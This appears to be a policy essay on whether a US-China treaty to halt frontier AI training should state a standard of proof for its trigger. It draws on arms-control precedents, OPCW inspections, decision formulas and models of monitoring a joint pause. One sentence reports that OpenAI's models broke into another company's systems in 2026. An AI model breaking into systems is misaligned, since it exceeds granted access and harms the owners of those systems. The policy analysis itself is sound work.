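Scher and colleagues expect each country to assume that the other is hiding chips, so their draft lets each run its own verification. A government that suspicious will wonder why its rival wants the standard left out. Washington was similarly distrustful in 1963, when it kept asking for seven inspections and Moscow offered three. Distrustful rivals have also signed vague texts. The 1972 missile freeze did not define a "heavy" missile, but American satellites could at least count the silos. Satellites cannot measure whether a model is dangerous, so a government worried about cheating would have less to rely on if the wording failed to restrain its rival.

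Legislatures are another difficulty, mainly in the United States, where a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate and senators have often wanted to know how cheating would be detected. Even an exact limit may not satisfy them. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but seismologists could estimate the size of Soviet tests only roughly. For years American officials accused Moscow of probable violations, while many experts thought the estimates were too high. The Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990, after negotiators had added a protocol with better ways of measuring the explosions, so the treaty took sixteen years to enter into force.

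A president could try to avoid the Senate by making a political commitment, as Trump and Biden both did in their understandings with Xi. That would be faster, and vague wording would attract less scrutiny. But a halt would have to bind private companies. After the United States joined the ban on chemical weapons, Congress passed a law in 1998 to apply it to American firms, and a halt on AI training would probably need one as well. Members of Congress would ask what evidence could shut down a company in their state, and the law would be harder to pass if the treaty didn't answer that question. China's leaders face no comparable vote, since their legislature does not normally defy the Communist Party. Leaving out the standard could therefore make the treaty easier to conclude in Beijing than in Washington.

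The largest obstacle to signing may be the halt itself. Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to stop AI development. They estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and they admit that the United States would lose its lead in a joint halt. Developers' mood changed in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI's leading figures are converging on the view that a slowdown may soon be necessary, though no company could risk slowing down alone. Even so, most of these figures were asking for the means to slow down later. Bessent's remarks in November suggest that the administration still cares more about staying ahead.

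Whether leaving out the standard of proof helps therefore depends on how far apart the two governments are. The invented figures below show the range of written thresholds each would sign.

| Washington would accept | Beijing would accept | What leaving the standard out would do |
|---|---|---|
| 40–80 percent | 20–50 percent | Save time, since any figure from 40 to 50 would suit both |
| 60–90 percent | 20–50 percent | Make an agreement possible where a written figure would prevent one |
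| No figure at all | 20–50 percent | Win Washington's signature only if it expects never to have to stop |

Leaving the standard out helps most in the middle row, where both governments would accept a halt on strong enough evidence but no single figure satisfies both. Judging by public statements, Washington is now closer to the bottom row. Beijing's position is harder to judge, because Xi can support human control of AI without supporting a halt. A serious accident could move both governments up the table. It might also bring their thresholds closer together, since both would be reacting to the same disaster, and they would then have less need to leave the standard out.

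The US and China still have to settle terms more basic than the standard of proof. Before the September talks, the consultant Paul Triolo predicted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* that the two sides would try to agree on terms such as "what defines a frontier AI model". The statements the two governments issued after the summit do not include a definition.

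## What would an unstated standard do when someone invokes the trigger?

Suppose two countries have signed a treaty that requires both to stop training if a model can design its own successor, but sets no standard of proof. The country with the more advanced models (the leader) has a new model that has just done worryingly well on a test, and the other country (the follower) demands a halt.

Let *p* be the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, *C* the cost of a needless halt and *L* the cost of a missed danger (the *F* and *M* of the first section). By the formula given there, a government should halt when

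*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

A halt does some harm even when the danger is real. The formula accounts for this if *L* is the harm from continuing minus the harm from halting when the danger is real. *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther 2026) derives the same formula for criminal trials. If convicting an innocent person of murder is ten times as bad as acquitting a murderer, a judge should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. On Günther's account, the threshold for a conviction is always above half, because a false conviction adds an undeserved punishment to the injustice of a wrong verdict. The threshold for a halt can be below half, since missing a danger may be far worse than halting unnecessarily.

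The follower has little to lose from a halt. Its *C* is 1 and its *L* is 9, so its threshold for wanting one is 10 percent. The leader would give up more and is less worried about the danger. Its *C* is 4 and its *L* is 6, so its threshold is 40 percent. A follower that was falling further behind might gain from a needless halt. Its *C* would then be negative, and it would want a halt even without evidence, so the leader has some reason to distrust the follower's demands.

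### One test result, two readings

Before the test, both governments put *p* at 10 percent. The test gives a positive result for 80 percent of models that have the capability and 20 percent of models that lack it, so a positive result is four times as likely if the capability is present (a likelihood ratio of 4). Out of 1,000 similar models, 100 would have the capability, and 80 of those would test positive. Another 180 positives would come from the 900 models without it. Only 80 of the 260 positives would be correct, so a positive result raises *p* from 10 percent to about 31 percent.

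The follower now wants to halt and the leader does not, and each is right given its own losses. Over the 1,000 models, the follower would lose 360 units by halting on every positive result (180 needless halts at 1 unit each and 20 missed dangers at 9 units each) and 900 by never halting. The leader would lose 840 units by halting on every positive result, but only 600 by never halting.

When the treaty states no standard of proof, the follower's lawyers argue that a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe must require no more than reasonable grounds. The leader's lawyers reply that nobody closes down an industry on less than clear and convincing evidence. Both readings fit the text, so the outcome depends on whether one government can impose a halt without the other's consent. If a halt needs both governments' consent, training continues, just as it would under a written standard of 40 percent.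 If one government's complaint is enough, as under the Iran snapback, the standard is in effect 10 percent.

The two governments disagree only over evidence of moderate strength. If *p* starts at 10 percent, the leader would also want to stop after a result that is more than six times as likely when the capability is present as when it is absent. A second positive from an independent test of the same quality would raise *p* to 64 percent, and both governments would then want to stop, but the model would probably stay in training while somebody designed and ran that test.

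### What a written standard would change

If the treaty had set the standard at 25 percent, the leader would have to stop at 31 percent. It would still prefer to continue, but could do so only by openly breaking the treaty or withdrawing from it. The standard would also give the leader some protection. If a result were only twice as likely with the capability as without it, *p* would rise to 18 percent, and the follower would want a halt but could not insist on one.

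The written figure helps much less if the governments disagree about *p* itself. If the leader had initially put the danger at only 5 percent, the same positive result would raise it to 17 percent, and the leader could say in good faith that the evidence fell short. It could also accept the starting figure of 10 percent but argue that the test was half as informative as the follower claimed, which would raise the probability to only 18 percent. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) argues that two rational groups can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, because what they should believe afterwards depends partly on what they believed before.

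Disputes about facts were common in arms control. In 1987 the Reagan administration published a list of twelve actual or likely Soviet violations, and the Arms Control Association answered each one. O'Neill compared the two documents and found that six of the disagreements were mainly about facts, such as whether underground tests had exceeded the permitted size. Two were mainly about the meaning of the treaty, and two were about both. Better definitions could have helped with those four. A standard of proof would have been relevant to the factual disputes only if both governments had accepted the same estimate of the facts.

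A treaty could avoid part of this problem by specifying how strong the new evidence must be instead of the final probability. Kaplow (2024) argues that tests based on likelihood ratios can clarify many legal standards, including the burden of proof. A halt treaty might require a test result that is at least three times as likely if the capability is present as if it is absent. For a government that put the probability of the capability at 10 percent before the test, this is the same as a 25 percent standard. Governments would not have to agree on that initial estimate, but they would still have to agree on how often the test is wrong.

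### Better inspections can leave more doubt

O'Neill's model shows why better inspections may not produce evidence so strong that the standard hardly matters. In the model, one government decides whether to cheat on a treaty. The other sees an indicator that reads either "guilty" or "innocent" and decides whether to accuse it. Both know how good the indicator is, and each chooses its best response to the other. His main example compares two indicators.

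| | Original indicator | Improved indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reading "guilty" if the other side cheated | 30% | 76% |
| Chance of reading "guilty" if it complied | 20% | 10% |
| Probability of cheating, given how both sides behave | 53% | 12% |
| Probability of cheating after a "guilty" reading | 63% | 50% |
| Probability of cheating after an "innocent" reading | 50% | 3% |

The improved indicator deters most cheating. The observing government knows this, so when it sees a "guilty" reading, it has to consider that the other side was unlikely to cheat in the first place. It ends up less sure of guilt than it would have been with the worse indicator, even though the new evidence is stronger. It is still better off overall, because there is much less cheating and an "innocent" reading is now very reassuring.

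Under a balance-of-probabilities standard, the original indicator would have proved the violation, while the improved one would have left the evidence exactly even. A halt treaty with excellent inspectors could therefore have few alarms, most of them doubtful, and a missing standard matters when an alarm is doubtful.

O'Neill chose his figures to show that this can happen, so they aren't evidence that it usually does. His model also fits some AI disputes better than others. A government can choose whether to hide a training run or tamper with a test, and good inspections would discourage it from doing so. But an honest developer doesn't choose whether its AI system turns out to be dangerous, so better tests for danger would normally make a positive result more convincing.

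### Less time to argue as the halt goes on

If one party suspected the other of secretly resuming training after the halt, the parties would need to judge evidence again. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a joint pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to detect this and restart its own programme before the follower overtakes it.

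At the start of the pause, the leader has 12 months to do this. That is longer than the six-month gap because the follower makes most of its progress by borrowing the leader's ideas, and it has less to borrow as it gets closer. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. A year into the pause, the follower would need only 8.61 months to catch up, and two years in, it would need 5.74 months, even though the gap between the two countries' models has not changed.

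In Gan's example, each country values the joint pause at 2.5 units, an open race at 1 and a secret advance that its rival fails to answer at 3.2. A 32 percent chance of catching cheating in time is enough to deter it, because a country that cheated would then expect 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, no more than it gets by complying. As the time available shrinks, monitoring costs more because inspectors have to work faster to keep that chance at 32 percent. After month 18.9, monitoring would cost more than the pause is worth to either country. Halving the price of monitoring moves that date to month 31.8, while doubling it means the pause can't begin.

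A fixed deadline for responding can also fail. Discovering a secret programme ten months after it began is soon enough for the leader if the programme began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year into the pause.

Gan assumes that every finding is true and public, so the model has no disputes over proof. It does include a delay between a finding and the response, and an argument over the standard would have the same effect as that delay. A one-month delay moves the last workable date from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9. By the same arithmetic, a delay of more than about five months would make the pause unworkable from the first day. By comparison, the IAEA Board took 22 months to get from a detailed report on Iran to a finding.

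In one variation of the model, a government has a motive to prolong the argument over the evidence. If an open race would be very likely to end in catastrophe, the leader may prefer to stay paused even after it catches the follower cheating, in which case its threat to restart does not deter the follower. A leader in that position would want to call the evidence insufficient, and could do so if the treaty stated no standard of proof.

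These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, and he acknowledges that he has no evidence for some of them. The dates also depend on the assumption that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. With his figures for the speed of progress, a follower that overtook the paused leader would still lose the race to build the most advanced AI once the leader restarted on schedule. His finding that the time to respond shrinks is more reliable than the dates because it depends only on computing power continuing to grow. Gan also finds that the time to respond is shorter from the outset when rivals are close. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

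A proposal in War on the Rocks for monitoring the use of AI chips would have the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow. If they also agreed in advance on how much evidence is enough, they would save time when they had little to spare.

### Experiments with uncertain thresholds

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, the economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested in the laboratory how people cooperate when they don't know where a dangerous threshold lies. They divided 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every member lost money, usually €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, knowing that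 neither was binding.

When groups knew the threshold was 150 chips, 18 of 20 reached it, even though half of them did not know exactly how much they would lose by missing it. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, 16 of 20 groups bought so few chips that they were certain to miss it. The other four still had at least an 80 percent chance of missing it, and all of them did.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) then compared five ranges with the same average, using 100 students for each.

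| Where the threshold could be | Groups that avoided the loss | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between the second row and the third, as the theory predicted. An expensive chip costs its buyer 95 cents after the five-cent return. If the threshold could be at any of *R* places, one more chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by 1/*R*, which is worth 15/*R* euros. With a range of 10 that is €1.50, so the chip is worth buying if the others are doing their share. With a range of 20 it is 75 cents, and each student does better by leaving the purchase to others. The cost and the benefit are equal at a range of about 15.8.

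These experiments are a limited guide to treaties, partly because the players were students who met once and had no inspectors. The threshold in the experiments is also like a fact of nature, and missing it causes the loss whatever the group has agreed. Writing "25 percent" into a treaty would not tell anyone how capable a model has to be before it is dangerous. The experiments therefore help to explain why governments find it hard to cooperate against AI risk under any text. A treaty that leaves out the standard of proof adds another uncertainty that negotiators could have removed: how much evidence triggers the duty to stop.

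Two of the results are still useful to treaty drafters. First, narrowing the range from 100 points to 30 achieved almost nothing. A phrase such as "credible evidence" may therefore be little better than no stated standard if it still lets lawyers argue for anything from 10 to 40 percent. Second, in the 2012 experiment, groups that faced only an uncertain threshold proposed higher targets than those that faced no uncertainty, averaging 166 chips against 152. They would have seemed safer from their proposals alone, but they bought about half as many chips, 77 against 151.

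### Weighing signatures against function

The chance of getting a working treaty is the probability that the two governments sign it multiplied by the probability that it then works, meaning that training stops when the danger is real. Suppose, again with invented figures, that they would sign an explicit text with probability 0.3 and that it would then work with probability 0.8. Its chance of success is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. If they would sign a silent text with probability 0.7 but it would then work with probability only 0.3, its chance is slightly lower, at 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

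In general, let *s* be the probability of signature and *w* the probability that a signed text works. The silent text is the better choice when

*s*(silent) / *s*(explicit) > *w*(explicit) / *w*(silent).

Leaving the standard unstated helps only if it raises the chance of signature by a larger factor than it lowers the chance that the treaty works. In the example, it makes signature 2.33 times as likely, but breaking even would require 2.67 times, which means a probability of signature of 0.8 instead of 0.7. Nobody knows these probabilities well enough to rely on so small a difference.

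There is some reason to doubt that leaving the standard unstated more than doubles the chance that governments will sign. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, observe that large, well-advised companies lobby for clearer rules and will accept less favourable ones to get them. When a rule becomes vaguer, a company that has already found its best level of compliance gains almost nothing by adjusting it, but becomes more likely to be found in breach by the regulator. A well-advised government might prefer a known standard for the same reason, particularly if it can't veto the finding.

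The calculation so far treats a failed treaty as no worse than no treaty. But governments that think they are protected may neglect other precautions, such as national rules for developers or emergency plans. Let a working treaty be worth 100 units and no treaty 0, and let *R* now stand for the damage from false reassurance when a signed treaty fails.

- The explicit text is worth 0.3 × (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × *R*), or 24 − 0.06*R*.
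- The silent text is worth 0.7 × (0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × *R*), or 21 − 0.49*R*.

*R* reduces the value of the silent text much more than that of the explicit text, because the silent text is signed more often and fails more often. It produces a failed treaty 49 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for the explicit text. If *R* is 20, the explicit text is worth about twice as much as the silent one, 22.8 against 11.2. If *R* is above 43, the silent text is worse than no treaty.

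But a treaty with a useless trigger might be better than none, which would make *R* negative. It could leave the parties with inspectors, a habit of meeting and a text they can amend, as the Americans and Soviets did when they settled the status of the SS-19 in 1979. The silent text would be the better choice if a failed treaty were worth only a little more than about 7 units. So people who agree on all four probabilities can still disagree about which text is better if some think a failed treaty would do slight good and others think it would do slight harm.

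The history of the Biological Weapons Convention suggests that a treaty with an unstated standard can do harm, since Western governments gave up their germ weapons while the Soviet programme grew. A looser comparison is American company law, which reduces the liability of firms that have effective internal compliance programmes. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec finds little evidence that such programmes prevent misconduct and argues that they may largely serve to make a firm look legitimate and protect it in court. A government accused of reckless training could likewise point to its membership of a halt treaty.

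### The case for leaving the line uncertain

When a line is exact, people know how far they can go. According to a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2012), by treating uranium enrichment to 90 percent as the sign that Iran was building a bomb, American officials signalled that they would probably tolerate lower enrichment. *Salami Tactics* (2021) also describes how expansionist states take a little at a time so that no single step seems worth a war. Inspections may not stop this. In *Verification*, a 1985 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Allan Krass concluded that inspections deter serious secret violations but do not significantly deter minor stretching of limits.

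A developer can influence how much evidence there is that its model is dangerous, even though it can't easily build a model that is exactly 24 percent likely to be dangerous. Under a written standard of 25 percent, a company whose first test put the probability of danger at 18 percent would have a good reason not to run another. It might also choose weak tests from the start. If the standard were unstated, the company could not aim to stay just below it.

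Krass found, however, that inspections do no better against governments that interpret ambiguous provisions to suit themselves. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, studied cases since 1918 in which states seized territory without first forcing its owner to give it up. Two-thirds of the seizures were in grey areas, such as places where the border was unclear. States looked for gaps in their opponents' red lines because they could take territory there with less risk of war. An exact standard permits everything below it, but Altman's evidence suggests that a vague one encourages rivals to test how much further they can go.

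Tests go out of date, which is a reason not to name particular tests in the treaty but not an argument against a written standard. If newer models all pass a test whether or not they are dangerous, its likelihood ratio falls to one, and a positive result leaves *p* at 10 percent, below a standard of 25 percent.

The better argument for silence is that uncertainty can make people cautious. Suppose a developer gains something from each extra percentage point of risk it takes on, but would lose a lot in a halt. If it knows the line is 25 percent, it will go to 24. If the line is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 40 percent, each point past 10 adds a one in 30 chance of a halt. The developer will stop at 10 if its loss from a halt would be more than 30 times its gain from one point. If the loss would be smaller than that, it will go all the way to 40. Uncertainty therefore makes some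 developers safer and others more reckless. Baker and Raskolnikov likewise note that a vaguer rule can slightly raise or lower the effort people put into complying.

Deterrence does not require the response to be certain either. With the improved indicator in O'Neill's example, the observing government accuses the other after only 62 percent of "guilty" readings, and cheating still falls to 12 percent. But that government can do so whenever it chooses, whereas a halt treaty with vetoes would let the accused government block the finding. The leader's developers would then see almost no chance of a halt at 10 percent or at 40, so uncertainty about the line would not worry them.

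The argument is therefore good for a treaty in which an independent panel can order a halt, a halt would hurt the developer badly, and the panel hears enough small cases for everyone to learn roughly what standard it applies. It is much weaker where each government judges for itself. Paula DeSutter (2009), who ran the State Department's verification bureau for more than six years, wrote that even the most intrusive inspections do little good if policymakers can't decide whether an activity is permitted.

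## Can a text win signatures and still have a working trigger?

Negotiators have options between writing "25 percent" into a halt treaty and writing nothing about the standard of proof. They could let a named body choose the standard, postpone it to a later protocol, require more proof for harsher responses, make the developer prove safety, or fix the voting rule and leave the standard open. Governments have tried versions of all five in other fields, so there is some evidence on how each works and goes wrong.

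### Let a named body pick the standard

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has 193 members and its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The treaty's drafters did not expressly give the OPCW power to name who carried out a chemical attack. During Syria's civil war, OPCW fact-finders could therefore confirm only whether chemical weapons had been used, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Investigation Confirms Syria Responsible for Three Chemical Attacks in 2017*. A joint OPCW-United Nations panel did name perpetrators until November 2017, when Russia vetoed its renewal.

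In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to have its staff identify who was behind the chemical attacks in Syria. The decision did not specify how sure the staff had to be. They formed an Investigation and Identification Team, which chose the standard of "reasonable grounds" because other international fact-finding bodies use it. Meeting that standard takes a sufficient and reliable body of information. In April 2020 the team reported reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had carried out three chemical attacks in March 2017.

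A low standard suited the team's limited job. The OPCW's (2023) report on the 2018 attack at Douma explains that the team is not a court and cannot make a final finding that a state has broken the convention. Member governments make that finding, but they did not ask for stronger proof. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council repeated the words "reasonable grounds" in its own decision, which *OPCW Presses Syria on Chemical Weapons* (Masterson, 2020) describes as the organisation's most formal finding of a violation since 1997. In April 2021 the full membership suspended Syria's voting rights, so a standard the investigators had chosen for writing reports ended up supporting a penalty.

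Russia and Syria had opposed the 2018 decision, as Al-Monitor (2023) notes. Russia argued that the convention gave the OPCW no power to assign blame and that only the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, could do so. New Lines Magazine's *A Notorious Syria Conspiracy Theory Is Definitively Debunked* accuses Russia of running a disinformation campaign that claimed rebels had staged the Douma attack. The OPCW team looked into the scenarios that Syria and other governments suggested and found nothing concrete to support them. Syria never let the team visit the sites, so it relied on 66 witness statements, 70 samples and more than 19,000 files.

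Russia objected to the team's existence, so a different standard of proof would not have satisfied it. The objection did not stop the team, and in 2023 Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council for the first time, according to FDD (2024), a hawkish Washington think tank. But the team's findings did not make President Assad's government cooperate. The members restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, a year and a half after rebels overthrew Assad (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026).

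If a halt treaty let the Inspection Panel set the standard of proof, Washington and Beijing would not have to agree on a probability. The trigger would still work, provided the Panel had to publish its standard before hearing its first case. But both governments would give up more sovereignty, because neither would know in advance what standard it was accepting. States that joined the chemical weapons ban in the 1990s did not know that a majority of members would later give the treaty organization's staff the power to name attackers. Washington and Beijing would probably bargain over appointments to the Panel instead of the standard, but appointments are easier to divide evenly than a probability.

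A government can also weaken such a body by withholding its dues. In November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because of unpaid American dues, and warned it might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria (Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). The United States had supported the investigations in Syria for years. A halt treaty could reduce this risk by having the parties pay several years' dues in advance.

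### Sign a framework first and a protocol later

When governments signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985, they agreed to study the ozone layer and exchange data but not to cut any particular chemical. Two months later British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century. They signed before scientists had proved what caused the hole, while an expedition was still collecting the decisive measurements.

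The Protocol also lets members tighten the cuts for chemicals already on its list. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, so long as it accounts for enough of the world's consumption. The decision binds every member without further ratification. A halt treaty could use a similar rule to revise its standard of proof.

The ozone negotiators had some luck, because a few companies made most of the chemicals and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. The same sequence worked less well for climate. Governments adopted a framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the United States never ratified the protocol.

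The main difficulty for AI is time. Thirty months passed between the signing of the Vienna Convention and that of the Montreal Protocol, which took effect 15 months later. In Gan's model of a joint pause, the burden of monitoring outweighs the value of the pause after about 19 months. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by only seven months on average since 2023. A framework that left training unrestricted for 30 months might be obsolete before negotiators finished its protocol.

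Finke proposes to get around this by capping training computation from the first day and postponing only the conditions for raising the cap. A new organisation would have five years to work out those conditions. If the parties couldn't agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any party could withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke chose that period partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, so a signatory would have time to respond if an outsider started building one.

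Restrictions that apply while the experts work are a clear improvement on the Vienna Convention. The weak point is that a state wanting to resume training can end the agreement after five years by rejecting every proposal and refusing an extension.

Drafters could use the same approach for a trigger by writing in a provisional standard, say 25 percent, while a technical body works on a permanent one. They would then have to decide what happens if the parties never agree on the permanent one. If the provisional standard expires, the treaty is easy to sign but soon has no standard. If it stays in force, the treaty keeps its trigger, but each government will bargain over the provisional standard as though it were permanent.

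### Demand more proof for a heavier response

An inspection disrupts a company for a few days, while a long halt could make a country lose its lead. A treaty could therefore require weak evidence for notice and inspection, stronger evidence for a short pause, and the strongest for a long halt. The treaty that created the International Criminal Court already raises the standard of proof in stages. Judges need reasonable grounds to issue an arrest warrant, substantial grounds to send a case to trial, and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. About 120 countries have accepted those standards, but the United States and China have not.

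The leader and follower from the previous section show why this could make agreement easier. The leader wanted a halt only if the probability of danger was above 40 percent, and the follower wanted one above 10 percent. Suppose a short pause is a quarter as burdensome as a long halt and prevents only half of the loss from a missed danger, because it just buys time, and an inspection is a fortieth as burdensome as a long halt and prevents a tenth of the loss. The same formula then gives these thresholds.

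| Response | Leader wants it above | Follower wants it above | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 14% | 3% | 11 points |
| Short pause | 25% | 5% | 20 points |
| Long halt | 40% | 10% | 30 points |

The two governments disagree less about small steps than about large ones. If negotiators set each standard slightly above the leader's threshold, the leader will want to comply whenever it accepts the Panel's estimate. The follower doesn't get the early halt it would like, but it gets inspectors and a pause much sooner than it would under a single high standard. A clause might read:

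> (a) If the Inspection Panel puts the probability that a model can design a more capable successor without human help at 15 percent or more, the party training it shall notify the other parties and admit inspectors within 48 hours.
>
> (b) If the Panel puts that probability at 26 percent or more, the party shall within 48 hours stop training and using the model for up to 60 days, while the Panel tests it again. The Panel may order another pause for the same model only on new evidence.
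>
> (c) If the Panel puts that probability at 50 percent or more, all parties shall within seven days stop all training runs above 10²⁵ operations. Training may resume when the Panel certifies that the safeguards in Annex B work.

Under this clause, the positive test in the previous section, which raised the probability of danger to 31 percent, would stop training while the Panel ran a second test. If that test were also positive, the probability would rise to 64 percent and the long halt would begin. If it were negative, the probability would fall to 10 percent and training would resume.

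Drafters would have to negotiate three figures instead of one, but they could trade them against each other. Beijing might accept a high bar for a long halt in return for a low one for inspections, or the reverse. A small increase in the chance of signature could make the design worthwhile. In the break-even calculation, the explicit text had a 24 percent chance of producing a working treaty. A graduated text would have a 28 percent chance if it raised the probability of signature from 0.3 to 0.4 and lowered the probability that the treaty works once signed from 0.8 to 0.7.

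A rival could use a series of short pauses to hold a company back, which is why paragraph (b) requires new evidence. Governments may never go beyond the lowest step, because inspections look like action and a halt is always expensive. The clause also relies on the Panel's estimate, so a government that thinks the Panel started from the wrong figure will dispute all three steps. And 60 days may be too short for a proper test, such as the long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported.

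### Make the developer prove safety

Under a reversed burden of proof, training stops unless the developer shows that it is safe. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that developers might ideally need international approval of a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use). They studied limits on computation instead because they thought AI safety was too poorly understood for a useful discussion of that ideal.

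Reversing the burden of proof does not settle the standard of proof. A follower that wants a halt above a 10 percent chance of danger will ask the developer to show a 90 percent chance of safety, and a leader that wants one above 40 percent will accept 60 percent. They disagree as much as before, but doubt now stops training. Leaving the standard out of the treaty therefore hurts the leader, which gives it a reason to want a figure in the text.

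Developers would also have a reason to keep testing their models, because they would need results to submit, but they might submit only the good ones. If a dangerous model has a 20 percent chance of passing any one test, it has a 67 percent chance of passing at least one of five independent tests. To prevent selective reporting, the treaty would have to require developers to register every test before running it.

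It is also hard to show that a model is safe. Finke describes an attempt to make one resistant to misuse. Testers spent 3,000 hours on it, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. A safety case based on that result would have looked strong, but when the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

If the burden of proof is reversed, so that developers must show their training is safe, no government has to accuse another of hiding a dangerous model or reveal its own intelligence. The draft superintelligence treaty takes this approach to medium-sized training runs, which need approval in advance. But this makes signing less attractive to whichever country is ahead, because it will in effect have signed a ban if no developer can make a convincing safety case for years.

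The rules on dumping waste at sea offer a rough precedent. The London Convention of 1972 bans the dumping of listed substances. Its 1996 protocol reverses the burden by banning all dumping except for a short list of materials that a country may permit after an assessment. The convention has 87 members and the protocol fewer than 60. China joined the protocol, while the United States signed it but has not ratified it. Many things affect ratification, so this is weak evidence that a reversed burden deters states. It is also consistent with the idea that the two leading AI states might react differently to one.

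### Fix the vote and leave the standard open

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another member state. The request must include the information behind the suspicion. The convention does not specify how strong that information has to be, but it does specify the vote needed to stop an inspection. The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop one that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. It needs a three-quarters majority to do so, as the OPCW's *Executive Council* page confirms. That is 31 of its 41 members. The accused state cannot refuse the inspection, although it can cover sensitive equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons.

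A voting rule can partly substitute for a standard of proof. Suppose the members of a large council vote honestly but differ in how sure they must be before they vote to act, with thresholds spread evenly from 10 to 70 percent. Whether the same evidence leads to action then depends on how many votes the rule requires.

| Voting rule | Action goes ahead at about |
|---|---|
| One member is enough | 10% |
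| Three-quarters must vote to stop it | 25% |
| Two-thirds must vote to start it | 50% |
| Every member must agree | 70% |

Negotiators may find it easier to discuss majorities than probabilities, because a voting rule does not reveal how much risk a government will tolerate. The United States and China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, so both have accepted inspections that they cannot veto. The law that Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the convention partly reversed this for the United States by letting the president refuse an inspection that could threaten national security.

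As far as public records show, no state has ever used its right to request a challenge inspection. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that there had been no requests since the convention took effect in 1997, and Scher wrote in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026) that this was still the case. Governments have asked the OPCW for ad hoc missions instead.

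Sudan is the latest example. In April 2025 the United States announced that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024, and it soon imposed sanctions without publishing its evidence. Sudan complained that Washington had not gone through the OPCW (Arms Control Association, *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon*). That October, Human Rights Watch's *Disturbing Reports of Sudan’s Military Using Chlorine Gas* (2025) called for a challenge inspection. By September 2026 several countries had taken the milder step of asking Sudan for clarification (The National, *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan chlorine attack inquiry*, 2026). Sudan's own committee reported finding no evidence, and the American ambassador replied that such bodies are "not a substitute" for independent verification (Flatoff, *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*, 2026). At the end of November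 the Executive Council, on which Sudan has a seat, was still examining the allegations (Matiashe, *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons*, 2026).

Governments do not request inspections because a request is a public accusation and may force them to reveal how they got their information. If the inspectors find nothing, they have cleared the suspect. The accused may also respond with a request of its own. The rule may deter violations without anyone using it, but it did not deter Syria.

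A halt trigger that depends on an accusation could go unused for the same reasons. Drafters could make inspections routine, or choose sites partly at random, so that a visit would not imply guilt. Scher suggests international search warrants, perhaps approved by a judge the host country has accepted. A judge would then decide whether a suspicion was strong enough, and the requesting government would get less of the blame if the suspicion was mistaken.

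In a treaty between only the United States and China, the voting rule must either let one government act alone or require both to agree. A larger council would allow thresholds in between, but it would also bring in other countries' loyalties. The finding against Syria needed 28 votes and got 29, with 3 against and 9 abstentions, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. When the rule requires two-thirds of all members, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. FDD (2021) counted 27 OPCW members that tended to vote with Russia and 38 that often abstained.

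### Bounded vagueness instead of binding limits

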